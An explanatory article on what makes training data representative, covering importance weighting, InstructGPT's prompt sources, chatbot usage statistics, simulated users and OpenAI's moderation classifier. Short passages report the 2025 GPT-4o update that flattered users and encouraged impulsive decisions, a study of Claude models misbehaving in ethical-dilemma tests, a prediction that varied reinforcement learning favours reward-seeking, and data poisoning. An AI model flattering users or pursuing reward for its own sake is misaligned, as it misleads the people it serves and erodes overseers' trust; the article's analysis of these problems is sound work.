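# Representativeness of training data: matching real requests, correcting bias and allowing for security

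## What it means for training data to be representative

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Its training set consists of those examples and how often or how heavily each one counts. If two developers start with the same archive of web pages, but one shows the model every medical page three times and the other shows it each page once, they have used different training sets and should expect different models.

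Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, learn in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in text, most of it from the web. Post-training then uses selected examples and feedback to turn the pretrained model into a usable product. The Allen Institute for AI published all the data for its Olmo 3 family of language models, so the proportions are known. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining (a token is a word or a piece of one), then 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and general knowledge, then a shorter run on long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts another 45 billion tokens in post-training, less than one per cent of the pretraining figure.

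Developers choose the mix of data within each stage. Ettinger and colleagues cut a pool of 9 trillion tokens down to about 6 trillion and repeated some of the better documents. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a mix of 12.5 trillion tokens put together to strengthen a language model's reasoning, programming, mathematics and Korean. *TokEval* (2026), a comparison of methods for cutting text into tokens, used training data with 266 times as much Russian as Tamil, because most real collections are about that uneven. Developers could call their data representative whether they chose it to suit what they wanted from the model, as in *Motif 3*, or to copy an existing imbalance, as in *TokEval*.

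### How the word came to mean several things

Statisticians argued over what "representative" meant long before machine learning. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces the argument to 1895, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a survey of part of a population could stand in for a full count. He wanted the sample to be an "approximate miniature" of the country. Some colleagues thought this dangerous because it would replace observation with calculation. By the 1920s most statisticians had accepted sampling and were debating whether to pick the sample by chance or by judgement.

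Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper did much to settle that debate in favour of random selection. It also changed how the word "representative" was used, because Neyman applied it to the method of sampling and avoided applying it to any particular sample. People can have unequal chances of selection as long as the statistician knows those chances and corrects for them afterwards, so a lopsided sample can support accurate conclusions. Importance weights, described below, rest on the same idea.

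The word "representative" has an older use in politics, where it implies that a representative is like the people represented. Chasalow and Levy think this history lends the word an authority that the data may not deserve. One of their examples is *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. Helen and Robert Lynd wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life", but left black residents out of their results. Newspapers received the book as a portrait of the nation. The Lynds had in effect sampled an ideal of America, and readers could not tell this from the word "representative".

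Machine learning has inherited several meanings of "representative". Researchers use the word for data that match a population's proportions, for data with equal numbers from every group, and for a subset that summarises a larger dataset. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) uses the last meaning. It scores an item as representative if the item contains many features that are common in the dataset it came from, regardless of how that dataset relates to the world. Nobody can check a claim that data are representative until someone specifies what the data should represent.

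### Reflection and coverage

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, reduce the confusion over "representative" to a few measurable concepts. Two matter most here. A sample is a *reflection* of a population if it has the same proportions, so a group that makes up 2% of the population makes up 2% of the sample. A sample has *coverage* if it contains enough examples of every kind of case, whatever its share of the population. They also examined how the idea of representativeness was used in 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two large conferences in 2021. Coverage appeared in 61% of the papers at one conference and 84% at the other, and matching proportions in 14% and 31%, respectively. Between 6% and 9% simply asserted that their data were representative.

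In practice, reflection and coverage lead to different samples. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard drew samples of about 31,000 people from census records for 195,665 working Californians and trained a simple linear model on them to predict income from age, education, hours worked, race and a few other facts. For reflection, they divided the population into 54 groups by age, sex and race and drew from each in proportion to its size. For coverage, they favoured people with few close neighbours in the data, so that unusual combinations of traits appeared often.

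On other Californians, the reflection sample did almost exactly as well as the full training data, with a mean squared error of 0.7915 against 0.7912. The coverage sample had about 5% more error, at 0.8321, but it narrowed the gap between the predictions for white people and for Native Americans, who were 0.9% of the records, from 0.24 to 0.16 on a scale where 0 means identical distributions. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better predictions, but a second measure, which takes people's real incomes into account, improved too. Across the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the model trained on the Californian coverage sample had the lower error in 41 of the 50 places.

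So reflection was better for predicting the population that supplied the data, and coverage was safer when the model might be used on a different one. The model was small and linear, and the effects may differ in size in large neural networks. Some regulators still ask for both properties. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) explains that the European Union's aviation safety agency treats representativeness and completeness as separate objectives.

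### Three possible targets

The *target distribution* is the mix of cases that a training set should resemble. Suppose a housing association's tenants report repairs through a phone app, and a model reads each message and decides whether to send the emergency crew. The association could reasonably choose from at least three target distributions.

- **The requests.** It could match the request distribution, the mix of inputs that users actually send. Nine messages in ten come from tenants under 65, and most concern taps, boilers and door locks.
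- **The people affected.** It could match its tenants, 40% of whom are 65 or over. Many of them dislike the app and rarely use it, but a slow repair harms them just as much.
- **A distribution chosen on principle.** Gas leaks might account for one message in five hundred. The association could decide that they should fill a tenth of the training set, because missing one can kill somebody.

Training data that matches the requests should give the fewest mistakes per message received. This is a strong reason to use it if the messages are a fair guide to need, but a weak one if older tenants stay away because the app serves them badly. Data that matches the tenants deals with that problem, but it requires messages from people who seldom write any. A distribution chosen on principle matches neither the real requests nor the real tenants, so it has to be justified by a judgement about which mistakes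 matter.

Chasalow and Levy describe a dispute in the 1880s over whether accurate data should settle how American life insurers treated black customers. The insurers charged these customers the standard rate for two-thirds of the standard benefit, citing mortality figures from the 1870 census and elsewhere. Their opponents answered that death rates could change now that slavery had ended, and that equal treatment was a right even if the rates stayed the same. Better sampling could have addressed the argument about changing rates, but not the argument about rights, because that was an objection to the target.

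### Distribution shift and importance weights

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data on which a developer trained a model and the data that the model meets. If the developer knows both distributions, there is a standard correction. Give each example x an *importance weight*

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x),

where p_source(x) is the share of such cases in the data at hand and p_target(x) is their share in the target distribution. Cases that are too rare in the source get a weight above one, and cases that are too common get a weight below one.

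Say the housing association has an archive of 1,000 messages and wants it to match its tenants by age.

| Sender | Share of archive | Share of target | Weight | Messages | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 90% | 60% | 0.67 | 900 | 600 |
| 65 or over | 10% | 40% | 4 | 100 | 400 |

Suppose a model sends 5% of the younger tenants' messages and 20% of the older tenants' messages to the wrong place. Its unweighted error rate on the archive is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. The weighted rate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%, which is the rate the association would see if all tenants wrote equally often, so it is the right quantity for training to minimise. Kimura and Hino (2024) give the general proof in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*. Multiplying p_source(x) by w(x) cancels p_source(x) and leaves p_target(x), so the weighted average over the source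 equals the unweighted average over the target.

The proof assumes that the right answer for a given input is the same in both distributions. Here, the hundred older tenants who use the app must write about the same problems, in the same way, as the older tenants who do not. They may well be healthier and better with phones, and weighting by age cannot account for that.

Developers also have to know the source and target distributions to weight the data. An association can count its tenants by age, but nobody has a table of shares for all possible photographs or sentences, so developers often estimate the weights with a classifier that learns to tell source data from target data. Sometimes even the target is unclear. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by engineers from the aircraft, railway and car industries, concedes that no one can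 demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. The engineers considered requiring only the test data to be representative, but could not agree. Under that rule, a developer might discover very late that the training set was poor.

### Where weighting breaks down

Weighting reduces precision. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which *FOSSIL* (2025), a paper on learning from small and unbalanced datasets, gives as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the archive above it is 1,000² / (900 × 0.67² + 100 × 4²), or 500, so the association's 1,000 messages hold about as much information as 500 evenly weighted ones. If only ten of the messages had come from older tenants, each would need a weight of 40, and the effective sample size would drop to about 61.

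*Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting* (Gelman, 2016) discusses a 19-year-old black man in Illinois who supported Donald Trump and belonged to the panel of the 2016 USC/Los Angeles Times poll. The panel had few young black men, so the pollsters at times counted him as heavily as 30 average respondents. He alone was enough to lift Trump's support among black voters into double digits. The poll's director, Arie Kapteyn, replied that trimming the weights would have left such groups underrepresented in the overall sample, and that removing the man would have moved the national estimate by less than one per cent. The Los Angeles Times made the same defence in *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages* (2016). Both points are fair, but the worst errors were in the estimate for black voters, a group the weighting was supposed to help. Gelman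 preferred to fit a statistical model that pools information across similar respondents and then apply it to the whole electorate.

As a compromise, the developer can soften the weights by raising each to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the older tenants' weight falls from 4 to 2 and the effective sample size rises from 500 to about 874, but older tenants then make up only 21% of the weighted archive, against a target of 40%. There is no general rule for choosing λ. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best value depends on things the developer usually does not know, such as the severity of the shift and the noise in the data.

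Large weights are a much worse problem for sequences, because the weight of a whole text is the product of the weights of its steps. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the steps are independent, the average squared weight of the text is also the product of the steps' average squared weights. If each step contributes a factor of only 1.1, a hundred steps give nearly 14,000, so a developer would need roughly that many old texts to match the value of one new one. This matters in post-training, where developers reuse responses that earlier versions of a model wrote.

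Importance weights can also have too little effect in neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and weighted one animal up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights mattered early on, but after many passes through the data, most of the networks behaved as if there had been none. A likely reason is that a network large enough to get every training example right can avoid the heavily weighted mistakes without making more of the others. Language models may stop well short of that point in pretraining. The OLMo 2 models made between 1 and 1.5 passes through their data, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). The result is more worrying for small datasets that a developer repeats many times.

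All of these problems are matters of degree, but if a kind of case is wholly absent from the source, p_source(x) is zero and no weight exists. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the weighted error is then always lower than the true error on the target, because the missing cases contribute nothing to it. The paper illustrates this with red and blue points in a grid of four squares, where the training data fill only the two squares on the left. Weighting succeeded with one arrangement of colours and failed completely with another, and a developer could not have predicted which would happen from the left half alone. The paper's remedy was to add a few examples from the missing squares to the training data. Similarly, an archive with no gas leaks needs a few examples of them added.

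### Three security concerns

Adding the missing cases is not always safe, and "security" covers three different worries about training data.

A model may learn something dangerous from its data, such as how to make a pathogen more harmful, and pass it on to a user who intends harm. Developers can respond with a *filter*, a rule or classifier that removes examples from the training set. A filter deliberately leaves a gap that weighting the remaining examples cannot repair. It also removes material that legitimate users ask about, which makes the training set less representative of real requests.

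In *data poisoning*, an attacker plants examples in a training set to change what the model learns. Pretraining uses a great many web pages, and anyone can publish one. Corrections that give rare cases more weight can increase this risk. In the archive with ten messages from older tenants, one forged message in that group would count as much as 66 messages from younger tenants.

**Exposure of personal data.** The best evidence of what people ask is what they have written, and some of that is private. A model may reproduce this private text, or staff may read it while preparing the data. Members of small groups are easier to identify, and they are often the people whose data a developer most needs to make a dataset representative. Chasalow and Levy warn that the search for representative data can turn into surveillance of those least able to refuse, and that inclusion gives people no control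 over how others use the data. Some critics, including the organisers of a 2019 workshop titled "Please Don't Include Us", have called for less data collection.

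## Chat assistants trained on what customers ask

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began early on to train models on its customers' requests. Its GPT-3 model could continue almost any text but was poor at following instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by post-training it on prompts that customers had typed.

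### Where InstructGPT's prompts came from

At first, OpenAI had almost no real examples to train on, because customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions, presumably because it followed them badly. OpenAI therefore hired about 40 contractors and had them write prompts. The contractors invented some tasks freely, wrote others with several worked examples, and based the rest on uses that people had described when they applied for access. OpenAI trained a first model on this material and put it on Playground, a web page where customers could try its models. The requests they typed there became the main source of prompts for later versions.

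Post-training had three stages. Customers supplied few of the prompts in the first stage and all of them in the last. First, contractors wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning on fresh prompts trained the assistant to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

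| Stage | From contractors | From customers | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating written answers | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% |
| Learning the rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% |
| Practice against the reward model | 0 | 31,144 | 100% |

OpenAI filtered its traffic before using it for training. It left out requests from products that customers had built, because it was easier to notify Playground users that it might train on their prompts. It also removed prompts containing personal information, dropped near-duplicates that began with the same words, and kept no more than about 200 prompts from any one customer. The cap made the training set match real traffic less closely but cover a wider range of requests, since a company with ten thousand similar requests could contribute only about 200 of them.

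Requests to generate text, such as a story or an advertisement, made up 45.6% of the customers' prompts. Open questions made up 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2%, chat 8.4% and rewriting 6.6%. More than 96% of the whole dataset was in English.

Other researchers were then using public collections such as FLAN and T0 to train models to follow instructions. These collections add a written instruction to each task in existing language-processing datasets. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection and had contractors compare the resulting models' answers to customers' prompts with InstructGPT's. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Public collections favour tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests,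 while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

Some of InstructGPT's lead comes from the ranking and practice stages, which the FLAN and T0 models never went through, rather than from matching. A fairer comparison uses the version of GPT-3 trained only to imitate written answers. Contractors still preferred it to the FLAN model about 70% of the time and to the T0 model about 73%, although it was trained on fewer than 13,000 prompts. Contractors had written nine in ten of those prompts, so the customers' exact words can't explain much of the advantage. It probably owes more to training on roughly the right kinds of task, with answers written by people who shared the judges' idea of a good one.

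### What people ask now

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million of these users' conversations. They had language models sort one message from each by topic, so that no researcher read any of the conversations.

| Topic | Share in mid-2024 | Share in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
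| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% |

In two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or rework text they supplied. Tutoring and teaching accounted for about 10% of all messages and programming for 4.2%. The share of messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% to 73% in a year, mostly because existing users changed their habits.

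More recent figures show that the mix of requests is still changing. Images and other media reached 7.8% of messages worldwide, and more than a tenth in Brazil and Colombia, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users wrote mainly in a language other than English by June 2026. A training set that was 96% English would represent these users poorly.

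Claude, Anthropic's assistant, receives a different mix of requests. The technology news site The Decoder reported that coding was its largest use in February 2026, at 35%. The ten most common tasks had fallen from 24% of traffic to 19% in three months, and Anthropic (2026) noted a rise in personal questions about sports, products and home maintenance, as one would expect if later adopters have more varied needs. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what they produced. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work together made up about a sixth.

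In the June figures, personal use rose from about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A developer who built a training set from one week's traffic could easily get the proportions wrong.

These studies also leave out some users and uses. Chatterji and colleagues excluded company accounts, people under 18, logged-out users and anyone who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, omits Codex, the company's programming agent. OpenAI warns that the data probably understate business and technical use.

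Researchers outside the companies mostly rely on public chat logs. The best known is WildChat, about a million conversations that people in 192 countries had with a chatbot running on OpenAI's models, after agreeing that researchers could publish them. Chatterji and colleagues used WildChat to check their automatic topic labels against human judgement. WildChat is a less certain guide to the mix of requests that assistants receive. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that public datasets lean towards casual use, and about a fifth of WildChat's English conversations are near-duplicates of others.

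### The case for matching requests

As in the housing association's archive, the most common cases have the most effect on a model's average error. For InstructGPT's customers, cutting the error rate on open-ended writing and brainstorming by ten percentage points would lower the average by 5.7 points, while the same cut on classification and question answering would lower it by 1.8. A developer who can collect only a limited number of examples should therefore collect more of them for the most common uses.

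Everaert and Potts (2023), in *GIO*, turn this idea into a procedure for choosing training data. They measure the mismatch between a target distribution P and a training set Q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)],

which is zero when the two agree and grows large when something common in the target is scarce in the training set. Starting from a small sample of the target, the procedure keeps adding whichever available examples reduce the divergence most, and can stop when it begins to rise.

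Everaert and Potts tested this matching on translation. A model trained on 14 million selected English–French sentence pairs out of 35 million scored 42.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. A random 14 million gave 41.4 and the full set 41.8. For German, training on 2.5 million selected pairs out of 4 million gave 27.9, slightly below the full set's 28.2. Matching let the models train on much less data and sometimes improved the result a little. They add that a model trained towards too narrow a target may do badly on anything outside it.

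Even a developer who cares only about average error should depart slightly from exact matching, by giving rare kinds of request more than their share of examples. Suppose that the error on each kind of request falls in proportion to n^(−b), where n is the number of examples of that kind, and that examples of one kind do not help with another. The average error is then lowest when each kind's number of examples is proportional to p^(1/(1+b)), where p is its share of requests. With b = 0.5, a kind of request that is 100 times as common as another should get only about 22 times as many examples, because a model learns more from the first few examples of a rare kind than from another example of a common one. OpenAI's cap of 200 prompts per customer also shifted the data towards rarer kinds of request.

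### Users are not everyone affected

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that OpenAI's customers did not represent all users of language models, let alone everyone the models affect. For most of the project, customers came from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees. Many customers were building products for other people, whose interests could differ from their own. A company might want an assistant that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, and a measure of demand based on the company's prompts would include that goal.

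The user base is also skewed, and the skew changes over time. Among active ChatGPT users whose first names suggested a gender, about 80% had typically masculine names in the first months after launch, but only 48% did by June 2025. In Anthropic's 2026 survey, about 30% of the Claude users who responded worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of employed Americans. Few were drivers, cooks or builders. Some people in these jobs may have little use for Claude, while others may have tried it and found it unhelpful, and usage figures cannot distinguish between the two.

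InstructGPT also took its requests from customers but its judgements of good answers from contractors. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one judge. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text particularly affects a minority group, that group's judgements might deserve more weight. This would apply importance weighting to the judges, but with forty contractors it could mean relying on one or two people, much as the 2016 election poll relied on a single young man.

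### What preference training does to small groups of users

The treatment of different varieties of English shows how hard it can be to tell whether training serves a small group. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared 287 requests in Standard American English and in six other varieties, including British English, African American English and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. They gave these requests to ten families of open models at each published stage of training and measured how far the replies moved towards the user's variety. On their scale, 0 means no movement and 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do.

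Post-training made replies more standard for nearly everyone. One OLMo 2 model's score for matching British spelling fell from 0.171 after pretraining to 0.058 after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Its score for matching African American grammar started at only 0.022 and fell to almost zero, though the model could still produce that grammar when asked.

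Judging by the replies alone, the training treated everyone much the same. Kou and colleagues then examined the training update itself by comparing two replies with the same content, one in the user's variety of English and one in Standard English. They calculated how far preference training had raised or lowered the probability of each, adjusting for reply length and for how likely each reply had been before the training. In all ten families, preference training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish.

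The finding is less secure than "all ten" suggests. Kou and colleagues chose this test after registering their plans. Their registered analysis found an effect in the same direction in nine families, but it was statistically clear in only two. They had also predicted that the gap in the replies between prestigious and stigmatised varieties would widen during preference training, but it didn't.

The scarcity of dialect in training data is part of the explanation. Only 0.81% of the prompts in one OLMo 2 preference set showed recognisable dialect, and 0.64% in the set for another open model, Tülu 3. Kou and colleagues added up to 20,000 pairs (14% of the set) that rewarded replies in African American English or Singlish, but saw no detectable change on dialect features outside the added examples. With 60,000 pairs, a third of the set, the model began to match its users more, but it also put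 dialect into replies to people who had written in Standard English. On a small model, changing the design of the pairs worked better than increasing their share. The redesigned set also penalised replies that used more dialect than the user had, or any dialect when the user had used none.

Kou and colleagues leave it to speakers of these varieties to say whether they want a chatbot to reply in the same variety. Matching training data to real requests can't settle this, because a request in Singlish doesn't show which kind of English the writer wants in reply.

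### Rare requests

When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The researchers suspected that the model had not learned to reject false premises because few of its training prompts contained them. A serious question can also have a false premise, such as when a person asks how much to take of the wrong medicine.

Contractors recorded whether each answer gave harmful advice or encouraged violence or self-harm, among other faults. Such answers to customers' prompts were so rare that OpenAI could find no statistically significant difference between its models. Getting better or worse at these cases would barely change a model's average error on the request distribution.

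ChatGPT is used so widely that even a rare kind of request can involve many people. Relationships and personal reflection account for 1.9% of messages, or about 50 million a day at June 2025 volume. Some presumably come from people in serious trouble.

However, models often learn more than their examples cover. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and follow instructions in languages other than English, although both were a tiny part of its post-training data. It often replied in English, though, to people who had written in another language. Developers cannot tell in advance which rare requests a model will handle well without more examples, so they have good reason to seek out those where mistakes would do serious harm. OpenAI later did this when it searched its traffic for harmful messages to train a moderation classifier.

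### Requests change with the model

Requests change as models gain abilities, so a training set that matches last year's requests will have few examples of whatever the next model makes possible. Customers sent GPT-3 few instructions until OpenAI gave it some ability to follow them. The share of ChatGPT requests that were for images jumped in April 2025, after OpenAI released a new image generator, and part of the increase lasted. Six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first weeks.

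Requests can also move from one product to another. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical help fell from 12% to 5% of ChatGPT messages because programmers had moved to coding tools and agents. If the same model runs those agents, a developer who cut programming data to match the chat log would make the agents worse.

People may also stop asking an assistant for things it does badly, as the older tenants might with the repairs app. The next training set would then contain fewer of those requests, and the assistant would stay bad at them.

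### Simulated users

A developer who lacks real conversations, or prefers not to read them, can have one language model play the user while another plays the assistant. (Apple instead learns what its customers write about, without reading their private text, by comparing synthetic emails with real ones on their devices.) Simulated users are inexpensive and can try a product that nobody has used yet, but they are noticeably unlike real people.

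Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found that better assistants are worse at simulating users. Post-training teaches an assistant to write complete, orderly and cooperative text, whereas real users leave things out, phrase requests oddly, reveal what they want a piece at a time and stop without saying goodbye. The researchers therefore trained UserLM-8b on about 344,000 WildChat conversations with the roles reversed, so that it learned to predict the user's next message, given a short summary of the user's goal.

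The researchers measured how varied the opening messages were by how rarely they repeated one another's words. Real users scored 94%, UserLM-8b 95% and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model playing the user, 74%. When GPT-4o acted as the assistant in coding and mathematics conversations, it succeeded 74.6% of the time with the usual sort of simulated user but 57.4% with the more realistic UserLM-8b. A developer who relied on the easier simulation would have overestimated the assistant's success rate by about 17 percentage points.

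*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real WildChat users. Each simulator was given the goals of 5,000 people who had wanted code and 5,000 who had wanted a piece of writing. A language model then described how each real or simulated user behaved, such as how fully they specified a request and how they reacted to an answer. Mehri and colleagues sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters and compared the share of real and simulated users in each. Their main measure is a symmetric variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for which 0 again means identical distributions.

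| Comparison with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real users on coding and UserLM-8b on writing, though the latter had an advantage because its training data overlapped with the test data. Larger models were not reliably more realistic, and one 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat a 70-billion-parameter one. Combining simulators with different habits narrowed the gap.

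Every simulator received a real person's goal, so the topics matched by design. The simulators did fairly well at making requests and giving background, and worst on tone and on the conversational moves people make from one message to the next. A developer could therefore build a simulated training set with the right share of every topic and still teach the assistant to expect customers who explain themselves unusually well.

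### When users reward flattery

Training data can be matched to what people like as well as what they ask. ChatGPT users can rate an answer thumbs up or thumbs down, and their ratings seem more representative than those of forty contractors.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it very sycophantic. It praised poor ideas, endorsed people's doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The update had done well in automatic tests, and the users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's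 behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

The incident is evidence against treating users' approval as the measure of a good answer. It is weaker evidence against training on real requests, since a developer can take the questions from users and have someone else judge the answers, as OpenAI had done with InstructGPT. Hired judges have their own biases, though. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. Using feedback from the public also gives anyone with an account a way to tamper with the training.

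### When training on similar cases is not enough

Even a developer who chooses the right target and matches it closely might get a model that behaves well only on cases resembling the training set. InstructGPT had a mild form of this problem. As it improved on customers' prompts, it got worse at several standard tests of reading comprehension and at translating French into English. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original pretraining text into the last stage of training, which made the training set less like customers' requests.

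*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) tested ways to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in a test made of fictional ethical dilemmas. Training directly on similar cases improved the models' scores on the test but not their results in separate audits. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is a different task from facing the dilemma oneself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs that behaved well also helped.

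A likely explanation is that advice has to include reasons, which a model can apply to situations that look nothing like the training examples. The target was a test of conduct rather than customers' requests, so the result doesn't show that matching requests is a mistake. But it does give developers reason to distrust a good score on cases that closely resemble the training set.

Greater variety may cause a different problem. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied reinforcement learning will favour strategies that work in every environment, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

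## OpenAI's moderation classifier: finding rare harmful requests

A developer who trains an assistant on customers' requests will see few that could do serious harm. OpenAI had this problem when it built a moderation classifier, a small model that reads a message and estimates how likely it is to break the company's rules. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built the classifier, including several things that did not work. It is the fullest public account of a system that had to match real traffic, treat groups fairly and catch dangerous messages.

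The classifier gives every message eight scores between 0 and 1. Five are for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three are for the most severe cases: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence.

### Why public data and random samples failed

OpenAI began with public collections of abusive text, but models trained on them did badly on its customers' messages. Much of the public text was short and came from Twitter and Wikipedia. Customers sent much longer prompts, which often included worked examples. The models also learned irrelevant patterns from the public data. OpenAI's testers found that the models gave high hate scores to texts containing a "#", probably because so many of the hateful training examples were tweets.

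The public datasets also define abuse in different ways. Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, outperformed OpenAI's on Jigsaw's test comments but did worse on text labelled under OpenAI's rules. So a public dataset can have the wrong labels for a company's purposes as well as the wrong mix of texts, and importance weights can correct only the mix.

Markov and colleagues report their results as average precision. To calculate it, they sort the test messages by score, highest first. For each harmful message, they find the share of messages from the top of the list down to that point that are harmful, then average those shares. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives roughly the share of harmful messages in the test. On OpenAI's traffic, a model trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.698 for sexual content but only 0.063 for self-harm.

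Only 0.04% of prompts sampled from real traffic involved self-harm, and 0.017% involved hateful threats. Labeling a random sample, the obvious remedy, would therefore have required annotators to read a million prompts to find about 400 examples of self-harm and 170 of hateful threats.

The rarity of harmful requests also affects testing. OpenAI's test set had about 5,500 messages from its traffic, and a random sample of that size would have contained perhaps two to five about self-harm. OpenAI presumably oversampled harmful messages for the test set too, in which case the classifier's average precision would be lower on raw traffic.

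### Three ways of choosing what to label

To find rare harmful requests, OpenAI used active learning, in which people use the current model to help choose which examples to label next. The company drew a large random sample of traffic, masked personal information and scored every message with the latest classifier. It then picked messages for labelling in three ways.

- **Random.** Some messages came from the sample by chance, so that part of the training set still matched real traffic.
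- **High-scoring.** Others came from those that scored above a threshold in some category and were therefore likely to be harmful.
- **Uncertain.** The rest had scores closest to 0.5, where a human label tells the model most.

OpenAI pooled these messages and adjusted the mix with *square-root weighting*. It grouped messages by certain metadata and gave each group a sampling weight proportional to the square root of its size. Suppose the groups are two sources of traffic, one with 10,000 messages and the other with 100. Weighted by size, they would count 100 to 1. Under square-root weighting they count √10,000 to √100, or 10 to 1, so the small source's share rises from 1% to 9%. OpenAI's cap of 200 prompts per customer for InstructGPT would have cut the ratio further, to 2 to 1. The square root is also the best allocation under the earlier formula for rare requests, p^(1/(1+b)), if doubling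 the examples of one kind of request halves the error on it (b = 1).

To test active learning, Markov and colleagues started two models on the same 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 messages from OpenAI's traffic, chose about 2,000 for labelling and retrained. One model got its new examples by active learning and the other at random. The table gives the share of chosen messages in each category, and what those shares mean for a batch of 2,000. (The random rates differ from those above, presumably because they come from another sample.)

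| Category | Random | Active learning | Per 2,000 at random | Per 2,000 by active learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 30 | 511 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 10 | 198 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11 | 128 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 3 | 62 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 2 | 37 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | under 1 | 13 |
| Any of the eight categories | 3.4% | 40% | 69 | 809 |

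One batch of messages chosen by active learning contained 37 self-harm examples. Annotators would have had to read about 41,000 randomly chosen messages to find that many. After three rounds, active learning had improved average precision more than random sampling in every category, and by up to ten times for rare ones.

About 60% of the actively chosen messages were harmless, and many of these were useful too. A harmless message with a high score is a false alarm, and training on its human label helps the classifier avoid repeating the mistake.

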